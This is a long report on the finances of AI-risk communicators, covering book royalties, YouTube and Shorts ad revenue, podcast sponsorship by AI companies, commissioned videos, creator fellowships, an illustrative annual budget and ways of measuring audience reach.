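Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025 after a public campaign for preorders. Soares asked readers for help in the announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025). He wanted public figures to start talking about the danger so that other people would no longer feel they had to discuss it in hushed tones, an aim unrelated to income. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one supporter's post on a forum for effective altruists, called the book the best explanation of existential risk from AI that its writer had read and cited endorsements from outside the field, including one from the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke.

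Advance orders are valuable because they usually count toward a book's first week of sales, and a strong first week can put it on a bestseller list. The author earns the same royalty on an advance order as on a later sale. Advance orders for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reportedly stood at about 5,000 at one point before publication. If all of them were for the hardcover, which Bulk Bookstore lists at $30, and the contract used the common rates, they earned $15,000 in royalties. After an agent's 15 percent, each author's half would be about $6,400, and the publisher would set that against any advance.

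The campaign did better at winning attention. The book reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong discussion. One reader was puzzled that a bestseller had so few Amazon reviews. Another thought that bookshops rely heavily on the list when deciding what to stock. If so, organised early buying would be worthwhile even if it were a poor measure of public demand.

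These positions show how the book ranked against others on sale that week, but not how much its authors earned. The later evidence is also mostly about recognition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and report that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page, The New Yorker and The Guardian put the book among their best of 2025.

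To mark the anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares offered 1,000 free e-books, worth about $14,000 at Apple's price of $13.99. A writer who needed the royalties would hesitate to give away so many, but they work at MIRI, a well-connected organisation, and wanted the book to change public opinion. A freelance writer can therefore learn little from their example about how to live on book sales.

### Publishing without a large publisher

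Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023), an introduction to AI risk for general readers, was published without a major publishing house. Authors who publish their own books get no advance and pay for editing, design and publicity themselves, but they keep far more of each sale. Amazon has long paid authors 70 percent of the price of e-books that sell for between $2.99 and $9.99, so a $9.99 copy earns about $7, less a small delivery charge. A traditional publisher commonly pays the author a quarter of what it receives for an e-book. If the retailer keeps 30 percent of a $13.99 sale, the author gets about $2.45, and the agent takes a share of that.

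A self-published author who earns $7 a copy needs to sell about 9,600 e-books to make the $67,000 that 20,000 hardcovers brought in the earlier example. Selling that many is hard without a publisher's sales staff or a place in bookshops, so self-publishing suits people who already have an audience. If one in twenty of a newsletter's 40,000 readers bought the book, the writer could sell 2,000 copies and make about $14,000 before costs. That would be useful extra income in a good year, but it would not pay for the time the book took.

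Even very successful authors can't count on old books for a steady income. Tim Ferriss, who has written five number-one bestsellers, published his sales figures in 2026 and called his catalogue the "cadaver on the table". *AI is killing the how-to book* (Centers, 2026) blames AI for the collapse, on the theory that people no longer buy instructions they can get from a chatbot. A book that argues a case may hold up better than a manual, but a chatbot can summarise the argument too, and books about AI date quickly. A year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky and Soares had to explain how much had changed since they wrote it.

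For most people who explain AI risk, a book is more likely to improve their standing than to provide a living. It gives a podcast host a reason to invite the author and a politician something to point to. It can also lead readers to a paid subscription, which earns the author more. One $8-a-month subscriber brings in as much in a year as the royalties on about 26 early hardcover sales, before the agent's share. If a book persuaded 100 people to subscribe, they would bring in about $7,900 a year for as long as they stayed.

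Newsletters can also sell books. The science journalist Melinda Wenner Moyer has written that her 2021 book still sells steadily every week and that her editor partly credits her Substack. Substack chose that testimonial for its advertising, so it doesn't show what usually happens. But it suggests that writers should build a mailing list first, so that they have people to sell the book to.

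## Advertising, sponsors and commissioned videos

Advertising lets creators earn money from an audience that pays nothing. On YouTube, they don't need to find advertisers themselves, because the platform sells the ads and gives them a share of the revenue.

### What a million views earn

YouTube sells much of its ad space by auction. Advertisers decide in advance whom they want to reach and how much they will pay. When someone opens a video, software looks for an ad that suits both the viewer and the video. YouTube's *How ads show on videos you monetize* warns creators that the software will not always find one. The viewer may live somewhere few advertisers want to reach, or may pay for YouTube Premium, which removes ads. A view with at least one ad is called a monetised playback.

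A video can carry several ads, so its CPM can be worked out in two ways. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views, of which 1,000 carried one ad and 500 carried two. That makes 2,000 ad showings but 1,500 monetised playbacks. If advertisers paid $7 in total, the CPM is $3.50 per thousand showings, or $4.67 per thousand monetised playbacks. Creators may quote either figure, which makes channels hard to compare.

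For long videos, YouTube pays creators 55 percent of net ad revenue, with no guaranteed minimum. Michaël Trazzi reported that advertisers paid an average of $14.80 per thousand monetised playbacks (the CPM) on The Inside View, his long-form channel. If ads run on half of one million views, advertisers pay $7,400 and the creator gets about $4,000. At that rate, earning $100,000 a year would take about 25 million annual views.

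The assumption that half of views carry an ad may be too high. AIR Media-Tech's *What Are Monetized Playbacks on YouTube?* puts the share at 34 percent for channels about gadgets and technology. At that share and Trazzi's CPM, a million views would earn about $2,800, and earning $100,000 would take 36 million views. AIR sells services to YouTubers, and its sample may not resemble channels about AI risk. Drew Spartz's earnings were closer to the first estimate. He made roughly $4 per thousand views on a ten-minute video and $7 on a forty-minute one, which had room for more ads. At $7, he would need about 14 million views to earn $100,000.

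Robert Miles needed grants because his videos would have earned little at these rates. He published four videos on his own channel in the year before his 2020 grant. If each drew his average of about 100,000 views, together they would have earned about $1,600 at $4,000 per million views. A hit can earn much more. One of Spartz's videos, about an experiment at Anthropic, reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. At the rates he reported for his other videos, it would have made $40,000 to $70,000, but creators can't count on a hit like that when they budget.

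Creators also earn some money when Premium subscribers watch their videos. YouTube (2026) sets aside 30 percent of net Premium revenue for creators, or 60 percent for the more limited Premium Lite. It divides this money according to what subscribers watch, then pays creators 55 percent of the amount allocated to their long videos. YouTube says creators earn more, on average, from a Premium subscriber than they did when the same person watched ads. The $4,000 estimate leaves out Premium income, so it is probably a little low.

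### Why short clips earn so little

Ads on Shorts, YouTube's short-form feed, run between clips, so they aren't tied to a particular creator's video. YouTube pools the ad money each month and uses part of it for music licensing. It allocates the rest among creators according to views, and each creator receives 45 percent of their allocation.

Spartz estimated that a short-form view is worth 10 to 100 times less than a long-form one. If a thousand long-form views earn $4, a thousand short-form views earn between 4 and 40 cents, and 10 million earn between $400 and $4,000.

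From February 1, 2027, creators with fewer than 10 million qualifying Shorts views in the previous 90 days will get no share of this money. Someone who posts one clip a day will need to average about 111,000 views per clip to qualify. YouTube has promised other incentives for smaller channels, including bonuses tied to shopping and brand deals, but these would reward creators for selling things, so they would be little help to someone explaining how people could lose control of AI.

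YouTube is also making it harder for newcomers to qualify for ad revenue. They will need 1,000 subscribers and either 20 million Shorts views in 90 days or 8,000 hours of viewing in a year. The hours target is far more realistic for most people. Trazzi has said that viewers watch about 40 percent of a good 12-minute video, and at that rate 8,000 hours is about 100,000 views of such a video.

### Which viewers and subjects advertisers want

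Trazzi's CPM was high, close to the top 2.5 percent in the United States according to figures he checked on a website. His viewers probably include many programmers and researchers, who buy expensive software and are in demand with employers. Abramovitch has pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street pays millions to advertise to potential recruits on shows such as Dwarkesh Patel's, which have fairly small audiences.

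Prices also depend on where viewers live and on the time of year, since many advertisers bid more just before holidays. These prices have little to do with who most needs an explanation of AI risk. Janet Oganah's TikTok audience includes people in East Africa who might not otherwise hear about the subject. If she posted long videos on YouTube, advertisers would probably pay less for those viewers than for software engineers in California.

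YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines* set out which videos can earn full, limited or no ad revenue, and they also apply to titles and thumbnails. A calm account of how AI could kill everyone should qualify for full revenue, because YouTube allows discussion of death that is neither graphic nor exploitative. Dramatisations are riskier, because a single ultra-graphic scene of mass killing can limit the ads on a long film. A very graphic spoken description of a tragedy can also limit them. Creators who tell stories about AI takeovers therefore have a financial reason to avoid showing the deaths.

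The rules are harder to apply to real harms. A report about someone who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot can earn full revenue if it avoids graphic detail. YouTube loosened its rules on several such subjects in January 2026. A video mainly about child abuse can get only limited ads even if it is not graphic, which could affect a report on AI-generated abuse images. YouTube's example of a video about viruses that can earn full revenue is neutral material with no intent to incite fear. A creator who warns that AI could help someone make a pandemic virus can't be sure of meeting that standard.

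YouTube can also stop ads on anything related to a "sensitive event", such as a terrorist attack or a public health emergency, though it may make exceptions for news and documentaries. If an AI system caused a disaster, the people best able to explain it might lose their ad income when the most viewers wanted an explanation. Software makes many of these decisions, but creators can request a human review.

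### A podcast that pays its host

Creators can earn much more per view by finding their own sponsors. Spartz estimated that sponsors pay five to ten times as much as YouTube's ads, or $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, though he stressed that the true range could be much wider. At those prices, a creator would need 1.4 million to 3.3 million sponsored views to make $100,000. The creator also keeps the whole fee, apart from any agent's commission. But it is hard to find companies that want to advertise alongside a warning about human extinction.

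Nathan Labenz's Cognitive Revolution earned about $500,000 over two years from sponsorship and YouTube, according to Chen and Abramovitch. Production cost about $250,000, which left Labenz about $250,000, or $125,000 a year. Unlike most of the channels in their comparison, the show did not need donations. Abramovitch thought Labenz's time was worth about $250,000 a year, which would bring the show's total cost to $750,000, two-thirds of which it recovered. Abramovitch was open to revising these figures, but by either calculation the show provided a good income.

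It did so with a small audience by YouTube's standards. *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, a listing by the advertising broker BuySellAds, gives the show just over 34,000 YouTube subscribers and more than 500,000 downloads a month. If downloads had been at that level for both years, the show would have earned about $42 per thousand downloads. This figure is rough because the listing may describe a later period and some of the revenue came from YouTube, but it is about ten times what Trazzi's CPM would bring in per thousand views. At Trazzi's rate, Labenz would have needed more than 60 million views a year to make $250,000 annually from YouTube ads.

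Sponsors pay so much because of who is listening. According to the broker, 42 percent of the audience have household incomes above $200,000. On its *Sponsor Our Show* page, The Cognitive Revolution promises advertisers an audience of founders, investors and executives. Suppose an advert costs $4,000 and reaches 100,000 of them. A company that makes $10,000 from each new business customer profits if one person signs up, while a company that makes $20 on a box of snacks has to sell 200 boxes to break even. Labenz reads adverts himself, and some include discount codes, which help sponsors count the sales.

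Newsletters can sell space in a similar way. Suppose a weekly newsletter has 40,000 readers, 40 percent of them open each issue, and a sponsor pays $40 per thousand opens. The newsletter earns $640 an issue, or about $33,000 a year. That is about as much as the writer would make if 1 percent of readers paid $8 a month, and about a third of what they would make if 3 percent did. Sponsorship also lets the newsletter stay free for everyone, which helps a writer who wants the warning to spread.

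### When AI companies are the sponsors

Companies that sell AI are often the most eager to reach people interested in it. Most of the advertisers on The Cognitive Revolution's *Sponsors* page sell AI products or business software, though the list also includes a life insurance broker, an electrolyte drink and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some sponsors build the most advanced models. The Cognitive Revolution's *In-AI Advertising*, an episode about putting adverts into chatbots' answers, opens with a Google DeepMind employee promoting the company's Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude sponsored an interview with the Chinese AI developer MiniMax that covered alignment and safety, among other subjects, according to the show's notes.

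This creates a conflict of interest even if a sponsor never asks for anything. A host who explains AI risk may need to tell listeners that a sponsor's product is dangerous or that its safety promises are weak, and the sponsor can respond by not renewing. Suppose three sponsors each supplied a third of Cognitive Revolution's $250,000 a year. If one left, revenue would fall to about $167,000. Production would still cost $125,000, so Labenz's pay would drop from $125,000 to about $42,000.

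Labenz criticises the industry on sponsored episodes. In his introduction to the episode that opens with Google's advert, he complained that the people building AI were too busy to think about its consequences. He also repeated a former OpenAI policy researcher's harsh description of a letter the company had sent about a proposed California law. The criticism is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI competes with Google, so it doesn't show how freely he would criticise a company that was paying him.

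Sponsors may also appear as guests. The broker offers a "Custom Podcast Interview" with a client, alongside ordinary adverts. Tasklet, which makes AI agents, has sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, and Tasklet's chief executive appeared on the show for the fourth time in May 2026, in *Three Kinds of Software Survive* (2026). Tasklet may not have paid for any of these interviews, and the head of an AI company is an obvious guest for a podcast about AI. But when a show sells both adverts and interviews, listeners need to know which interviews a sponsor has paid for.

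### Paying for the whole video

An ordinary sponsor buys a minute or so in a video the creator would have made anyway. On a commissioned video, the sponsor and creator can work together much more closely, as ControlAI and Rational Animations did on an explainer that adapts the main points of *The Compendium*, an online text about the danger of extinction from AI. Arthur Frost, a writer at Rational Animations, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on it through several rounds of revision.

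The finished video projects AI progress from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to systems far more capable than all of humanity. It argues that, on the present path, such systems would probably drive people to extinction. At the end, the narrator thanks ControlAI for making the video possible, says the subject has always mattered to the studio, and sends viewers to ControlAI's website. The studio provided the animation and an existing audience, and ControlAI provided money and much of the argument. Because the two already agreed about the danger, this case is little guide to what happens when a funder and a creator disagree.

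Hank Green's paid work with ControlAI was a less obvious match, since he leans toward thinking it silly to expect AI to kill everyone. In a statement quoted in the Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A viewer who saw only the commissioned episode would miss that balance, which is one reason people argue about how creators should label such videos.

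ControlAI pays creators because it has hardly any audience of its own. By April 2026, its YouTube channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and the episode ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, Green's science channel, received 1.8 million. Miotti explained that much of the public now gets its information from creators. These view counts support using established channels, but they don't measure whether viewers changed their minds.

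They also don't show whether the videos were good value, because ControlAI does not appear to have published what it paid. At Spartz's estimated rates for ordinary sponsorship, an advert in a video with 1.6 million views would cost $48,000 to $112,000. A whole video might cost more, since the creator gives up the choice of subject as well as a minute of airtime, but a creator who cares about AI risk might charge less. The same video could also earn about $6,500 from YouTube's ads at Trazzi's rate. One well-paid commission could therefore earn an independent creator more than a year of automatic advertising would.

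### Pay by the view

People with smaller followings can join schemes that pay based on how many people watch. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) proposed recruiting more than 100 creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers each. The Center for AI Safety, Apart Research and ControlAI would supply topics. Singh's team would turn research papers into briefs with talking points, visuals and suggested angles, and the creators would decide how to present the material. The team would check each video for accuracy before it was published.

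Payment would depend on a video's views seven days after publication: nothing below 5,000, $100 for 5,000 to 50,000, $200 for up to 100,000, and $400 for anything above that. Because the payments are flat within each band, the rate per thousand views would range from $20 at 5,000 views to 40 cents at a million. A creator just below 50,000 views on the sixth day would have a good reason to seek a few more.

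For short clips, this still pays far more than advertising. By Spartz's estimates, YouTube would pay between $4 and $40 for 100,000 short-form views, and the scheme would pay $400. Singh reported that the first ten creators had made more than 15 videos and drawn over a million views. The proposal asked for $55,000 to fund about 275 more videos, but it had raised nothing six days before its December 2025 deadline.

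Even with full funding, the scheme would have provided only occasional income. Singh expected half the videos to fall in the lowest band and a fifth in the highest, for an average payment of $190. With 100 creators making 275 videos between them, each would have received a little over $500 on average. Oganah made 247 videos in 233 days. If each had passed 100,000 views within a week and the scheme had paid for them all, she would have earned $98,800.

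## Getting started and keeping going

A newcomer should expect to work for a year or more before anyone pays for the videos. Shapira made Doom Debates without pay for its first year. A law student from Chile, whom a Transformer reporter met at the Berkeley camp, had posted carefully researched science videos in Spanish for three years and gained nearly 100,000 followers. Spartz has written that it normally takes years to get any meaningful traction on YouTube.

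### What the first year costs

Spartz told Chen and Abramovitch that his channel, Species, had taken $100,000 in production costs and about a year of his own time, valued at the same amount. These figures are the closest thing to a public first-year budget. Someone had to pay the production costs, but the figure for his time is an estimate of what his work was worth, and he may never have received that money. Someone with the same production costs who could live on $50,000 would need $150,000 for the year. At the $4 to $7 per thousand views that Spartz has reported earning from YouTube's ads, recovering the production costs alone would take 14 million to 25 million views.

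Spartz has not published a breakdown of those costs, but Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB-1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, shows where such money can go. A summary of the film's post-mortem, *SB-1047 Documentary*, puts editing at about 45 percent of the $157,000 budget (roughly $71,000). Motion graphics and custom music and sound were the next largest costs. Trazzi's pay as director was about 9 percent, or $14,000. Over the 27 weeks the film took, that is about $520 a week, a quarter of what his TikTok grant paid him.

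Trazzi had planned to finish the film in six weeks for $55,000. He hired too few people at first, wildfires disrupted his main editor's work, and the team had to redo parts of a draft it had rushed out for a conference. The film cost about $14,000 more than the roughly $143,000 he raised, and that shortfall was about as much as his entire pay. An explainer filmed at a desk is easier to budget for, but a beginner who hires an editor by the week also risks going over budget.

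Beginners can spend far less. Shapira spent $250 a month on clips and thumbnails, or $3,000 a year, which was 3 percent of Spartz's production costs. Creators who spend less have to do more of the work themselves and learn several skills at once. A commenter on Chen and Abramovitch's study thought it was "incredibly hard to start right now" because newcomers had to understand YouTube's algorithms, find good editors and write engaging scripts. Paying an editor helps, but a creator who buys scripts may never learn to write them.

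Small, quick grants can pay for a trial. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 Manifund post, recommends the Rapid Grants offered by BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. It also describes $10,000 grants from Leo Gao, who had made ten by then, mostly for technical research. That amount would have covered Shapira's early contractors for more than three years, or Spartz's production for about five weeks.

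### The Frame Fellowship

The Frame Fellowship began as a proposal by Mox, a San Francisco workspace that works closely with Manifund, to pay 20 creators to make videos and podcasts full-time for three months. The programme that opened in January 2026 took 11 people for eight weeks, about a third as much training in total.

More than 150 people applied, so about 7 percent got in. Akshyae Singh, who runs the fellowship, wanted different kinds of presenters from those already in the field. In a forum post, he described AI safety as largely white, male and concentrated in the Bay Area, and argued that people trust speakers they can relate to. He aimed for equal numbers of women and men. Most of the first fellows knew how to make videos but were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 60 percent of what they made during the programme had to be about AI's effects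 on society. Videos about automation at work counted, so fellows did not have to focus on extinction.

Most sessions with mentors, including Robert Miles and Spartz, took place in the first week, which left fellows the rest of the time to make videos. They filmed together every week and met every two weeks to discuss what was holding them up. At the closing event Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI safety group Palisade Research, told the audience that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He had learned to explain his fears by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers.

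It is unclear how much of the cost fellows had to cover themselves. According to *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, fellows would receive flights, housing, meals and a stipend. The website carried a warning that AI had written the listing, so this may be wrong. After Frame accepted him, Sixsmith asked Manifund's donors for $12,500 in *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship* to cover flights from the Netherlands, housing and living costs. He had raised nothing with 19 days left, although he had already won the top prize in a Future of Life Institute video contest and built several social media pages with more than 50,000 followers each.

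Singh reported in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the fellows made more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views. Each fellow made about three pieces a week, and the pieces averaged 27,000 views. If all the views had been on long videos earning $4 per thousand views, each fellow would have made about $2,500 in two months. If they had all been on short clips, Spartz's estimates suggest that the whole group would have earned between $280 and $2,800 in total.

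More important for their income, 60 percent of them, six or seven people, later received funding, contracts or partnerships. Mateus De Sousa's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000, although he had only about 5,000 followers at the end. Seismic, a foundation that researches public opinion about AI, hired him for content strategy, and the Future of Life Institute gave him enough money to continue full-time for a year. Veronica Hylak, who makes videos about people who develop delusions after using chatbots, won a contract with the Center for AI Safety. Singh did not publish the amounts, and some of the partnerships may have been unpaid.

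These are the organiser's own figures, and there is no comparison group. Frame chose people it expected to do well, at a time when AI was constantly in the news, so some of them would have grown anyway. The eleven applicants who came closest to getting in would make a useful comparison, but nobody has reported what happened to them. ControlAI and Seismic, two of the organisations that gave fellows money or work, were also Frame's partners. Those partnerships make the programme more useful to someone who needs introductions, but support from partners is weak evidence that fellows could have found paying clients by themselves.

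The first group found eight weeks too short, so the second group's programme ran for ten, from September 7 to November 15, 2026. Frame chose 14 people from hundreds of applicants, partly for how much each would gain from being in San Francisco. Choosing people this way should make the programme more likely to change what its fellows do. Few were beginners. They included a former CNBC correspondent, a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, and the founder of a media company with more than a million subscribers. A software engineer was leaving Oracle to make technical explainers. Three weeks after the programme ended, Frame did not appear to have published any results.

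### Plz Don't Kill Us

Plz Don't Kill Us, the camp held in Berkeley in July 2026, was much easier for a complete beginner to enter. Its organisers were Aella, a writer and sex researcher with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at the conference centre where it took place. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, written under the name ratorthodox, Fernandez traced the idea to Aella's consulting work for an organisation that warns about AI, where she had watched staff prepare a project and felt sure she could do better.

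The fellows lived at the centre for free for the month and received a $2,000 stipend, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*. In return, each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the 11:59 p.m. deadline had to leave. If all of the nearly 60 fellows had lasted the month, they would have made about 1,800 videos, seven times as many as Frame's first group.

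The videos could be about anything, provided they were not cruel or carelessly wrong. The organisers hoped that people who built loyal audiences on other subjects would later choose to talk about AI risk. Critics regard this plan as manufacturing a popular movement.

Frame looked for skill and expertise, while Plz Don't Kill Us looked mainly for people who would enjoy being there. The application took about half an hour and included a short video and a deliberately crude question about sex with a cow. One organiser said the question let people who would be shocked by the company rule themselves out. Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly every fellow Transformer interviewed had applied because of Aella. This approach probably produced a group who got on well, but it must also have put off capable people who disliked the joke or distrusted a month-long residence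 that advertised its lack of an HR department.

Most of the fellows never had a viral video. The most-watched video on the camp's feed was a sketch about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. The largest reported success about AI was Avisha NessAiver's video correcting false claims about data centres' water use, which drew more than 6 million views. He was already an accomplished science communicator, and his subject was a mistaken criticism of AI, so the video is little evidence of whether the camp can teach beginners to explain AI risk. When Transformer published its account, the organisers had not yet done a full review. They have not reported whether anyone went on to earn a living from videos.

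People who can't move to California for a month can practise at home. *The Vidhaven Challenge* invited anyone to post an original video of at least 30 seconds every day in June 2026 and share the link in an online chat group before midnight. Participants had to use their own face or voice and could not use AI-generated video or audio. This gives beginners a deadline and some company without their having to be selected. Even those who give up after ten days learn something useful before leaving a job.

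### How many people last

Nobody appears to have counted how many people who start explaining AI risk are still doing it a few years later. Evidence about creators in general is discouraging. The average paid publication on Substack earns its writer perhaps $7,900 a year. Spartz studied success rates on YouTube and concluded that a video 10 percent better than its competitors might get ten times as many views. A creator who makes twelve good videos in a year may therefore get most of their views from one of them, without being able to predict which.

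Spartz made that point while supporting Trazzi's application for TikTok funding. He put Trazzi's YouTube channel in roughly the top 2 percent, and ranked Trazzi among the five best informed of about 100 effective altruists he had spoken to about media work. He may have been generous, since he was recommending the project and gave it $2,000. But even a place in the top 10 percent would put Trazzi's channel ahead of most, and he still relied on grants. Most people with smaller channels therefore have little chance of living on income from their viewers alone.

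Some creators who do well then move on to other work. After the Frame Fellowship, Trazzi organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and began planning one for 1,000. De Sousa took on work for Seismic. Petr Lebedev, whom Singh considers a model communicator, works at Palisade Research. An organisation can offer a salary and colleagues, so a creator who has proved they can hold an audience has good reasons to join one. They may keep explaining AI risk for years, but no longer independently.

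People who stopped because the money ran out are much harder to find. They have no reason to write about it, and training programmes prefer to publicise their successes. The known careers therefore make the work look more secure than it is.

There is hardly any evidence about burnout either. The creator behind Siliconversations, who has called the career very lonely, wrote in a testimonial for the Frame fellowship that its support was likely to reduce burnout. He was one of its mentors. His testimonial shows that an experienced creator takes the problem seriously, but not how common it is. The strains of the work include irregular pay and, on short-form feeds, pressure to post every day. Some creators also hear from people in distress. Hylak has received hundreds of messages from people who say they have experienced delusions involving AI, and most video makers have no training in how to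 answer such messages.

The company of other fellows may be one of the most valuable things the programmes provide. Frame's first fellows chose to share a house. Fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us were enthusiastic about living together, and some talked of setting up houses for creators afterwards. A shared house also reduces rent, though in the Bay Area it may still cost more than living alone in a cheaper city.

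### A year's budget for one creator

An imaginary creator who has got through the early years makes twelve long videos a year, which draw 2 million views in total, and writes a newsletter with 10,000 readers. YouTube's ads bring in $4 per thousand views. Sponsors pay $30 per thousand, the low end of Spartz's estimate, but she finds them for only a quarter of her views. One percent of her newsletter readers pay $8 a month. She also has a $60,000 grant, makes one commissioned video and receives a few donations. A freelance editor charges her $1,500 a video.

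The first column of figures shows a year with the grant. The second shows a year in which the grant has ended and she changes nothing. In the third, the grant has also ended, but she edits the videos herself instead of using an editor and makes half as many, which halves her income from ads and ordinary sponsors. The amounts are illustrative.

| | With the grant | Grant ends | Grant ends, no editor |
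|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Sponsors | $15,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Commissioned video | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| YouTube ads | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Subscriptions | $7,900 | $7,900 | $7,900 |
| Donations | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| **Total income** | **$103,900** | **$43,900** | **$32,400** |
| Editor | $18,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| Equipment, software, music and travel | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
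| **Left for the creator, before tax** | **$76,900** | **$16,900** | **$23,400** |

With the grant, she lives about as well as an employee on $55,000 to $64,000, by Habryka's estimate of the extra costs of self-employment. She has six sources of income, but the grant supplies 58 percent of the total. When it ends, the amount she can live on falls by more than that, 78 percent, because she still has to pay the editor and the other bills. If she does without the editor, she gets back only $6,500 and publishes half as much, which makes it harder to attract the next funder.

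To replace the grant, she would need another 15 million ad-supported views a year on YouTube or about 760 more paying subscribers. Sponsors are a better prospect. If she found one for every video, she would earn another $45,000, three-quarters of what she had lost, but she would need to find companies all year round that were willing to appear beside a warning about human extinction.

More probably, she would apply for another grant. Each month without one costs her $5,000, so a six-month gap would cost $30,000, almost five months of what she normally has to live on. To get through the gap without cutting back, she would need to have saved that much during the first grant.

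## How many people the work reaches

The 2 million views in that budget could come from 2 million people who each watched one video, or from about 170,000 who each watched all twelve. Other common measures of reach are also incomplete.

### What each measure counts

A channel's subscriber count includes many people who have stopped watching but never unsubscribed. AI Explained, a channel about new AI models and research, had 423,000 subscribers in May 2026, according to SocialPruf's *AI Explained (@aiexplained-official) Youtube Stats & Analytics* (2026). Its 33 videos from the previous year had 3.11 million views, or about 94,000 each. Even if every viewer was a subscriber, fewer than a quarter of subscribers saw a typical video. Google's *Check your YouTube subscriber count* explains that the public also sees only a shortened count. In April 2025 the public figure for Rational Animations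 stayed at 350,000 for nine days before moving to 351,000, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025).

Platforms count a view at different points. YouTube doesn't publish its exact rule for long videos, though creators often assume that someone has to watch for about 30 seconds. For Shorts, it has counted every start and replay since March 2025. TikTok also counts a view as soon as a clip starts, and X counts one when a post appears on someone's screen. A clip's view count on Shorts, TikTok or X therefore includes people who swiped past it within a second.

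One of Trazzi's TikToks had 1.4 million views. He reported that 15.5 percent of viewers, or about 217,000 people, watched all of it, but he also reported 10 percent retention at the end, which would mean 140,000. About 11,000 people followed his account afterwards, less than 1 percent of the view count.

Watch time is a better guide to attention. It is measured in viewer-minutes, each of which is one minute of a video watched by one person. On average, viewers watched 12 percent of Trazzi's most viewed podcasts, compared with the 40 percent he reported for a good 12-minute video. The podcasts compare better in minutes, because 12 percent of a two-hour interview is more than 14 minutes, while 40 percent of a 12-minute video is just under five. The podcast average may also combine many people who left almost at once with a few who stayed for the whole conversation.

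Only the creator can see a video's watch time, so outsiders estimate it from views and length. When he had no better figure, Abramovitch generally assumed that people watched 33 percent of a video. For a two-hour podcast like Trazzi's, that would give 40 minutes per view, nearly three times the real figure. The method can also give totals that are too low. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Robert Miles's channel, and Miles replied that the real total was 46.4 million.

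Podcast download and newsletter open counts partly measure what apps do automatically. Under the advertising industry's standard, a download counts once an app has fetched about a minute of audio, even if nobody plays it. Newsletter services record an open when an invisible image in the email loads. Apple's Mail app can load that image in advance, so an unread email may count as opened, while someone who blocks images can read the email without being counted. Book sales are simpler to count, but one copy may have several readers or none.

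### Audiences by channel

The March 2026 LessWrong post *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* lists nine YouTube channels worth following on the risk from artificial superintelligence. They include The AI Risk Network and Lethal Intelligence as well as better-known channels such as Species and Doom Debates. The post argues that a channel's growth matters more than its size, because channels tend to grow exponentially.

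Rational Animations has gained subscribers faster as it has grown. It gained about 4,000 in the month before April 21, 2025. By August 17, 2026, it had 470,000, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. That is an average gain of about 7,400 every 30 days between the two dates. Total views rose from 22.9 million to 34.2 million over the same period. OutlierKit attributes 27 percent of the channel's views to Shorts, so part of the increase may come from clips that people barely watched.

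The table gives the most recent dated counts where they exist. The figure for Miles comes from Pour, in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*. The figure for Digital Engine, John Leaver's channel about AI, comes from the social media analytics site LunarCrush.

| Channel, podcast or newsletter | Audience | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Engine | 581,000 YouTube subscribers | Early 2026 | LunarCrush |
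| Rational Animations | 470,000 YouTube subscribers | August 2026 | OutlierKit |
| AI Explained | 423,000 YouTube subscribers | May 2026 | SocialPruf |
| Species | More than 300,000 YouTube subscribers | April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Robert Miles | 145,000 YouTube subscribers | November 2023 | Pour |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 34,000 YouTube subscribers and more than 500,000 podcast downloads a month | Undated | BuySellAds |
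| Doom Debates | About 1,000 newsletter subscribers | February 2026 | Shapira |

Miles almost certainly has more subscribers now than he had three years ago. Digital Engine and AI Explained cover a lot of AI news that has little to do with severe harm, so their totals overstate the audience for AI risk. The Cognitive Revolution is much smaller than they are on YouTube, but if it published ten episodes a month, each would average more than 50,000 downloads. Newsletters are the hardest to compare because Substack lets writers hide how many subscribers they have.

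### A few videos hold most of the views

The most popular video on Rational Animations has 5.5 million views, 16 percent of the total for the channel's 118 videos. It is about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns, so it probably taught few people about AI risk. The channel's videos average about 290,000 views, but a typical recent one gets closer to 244,000.

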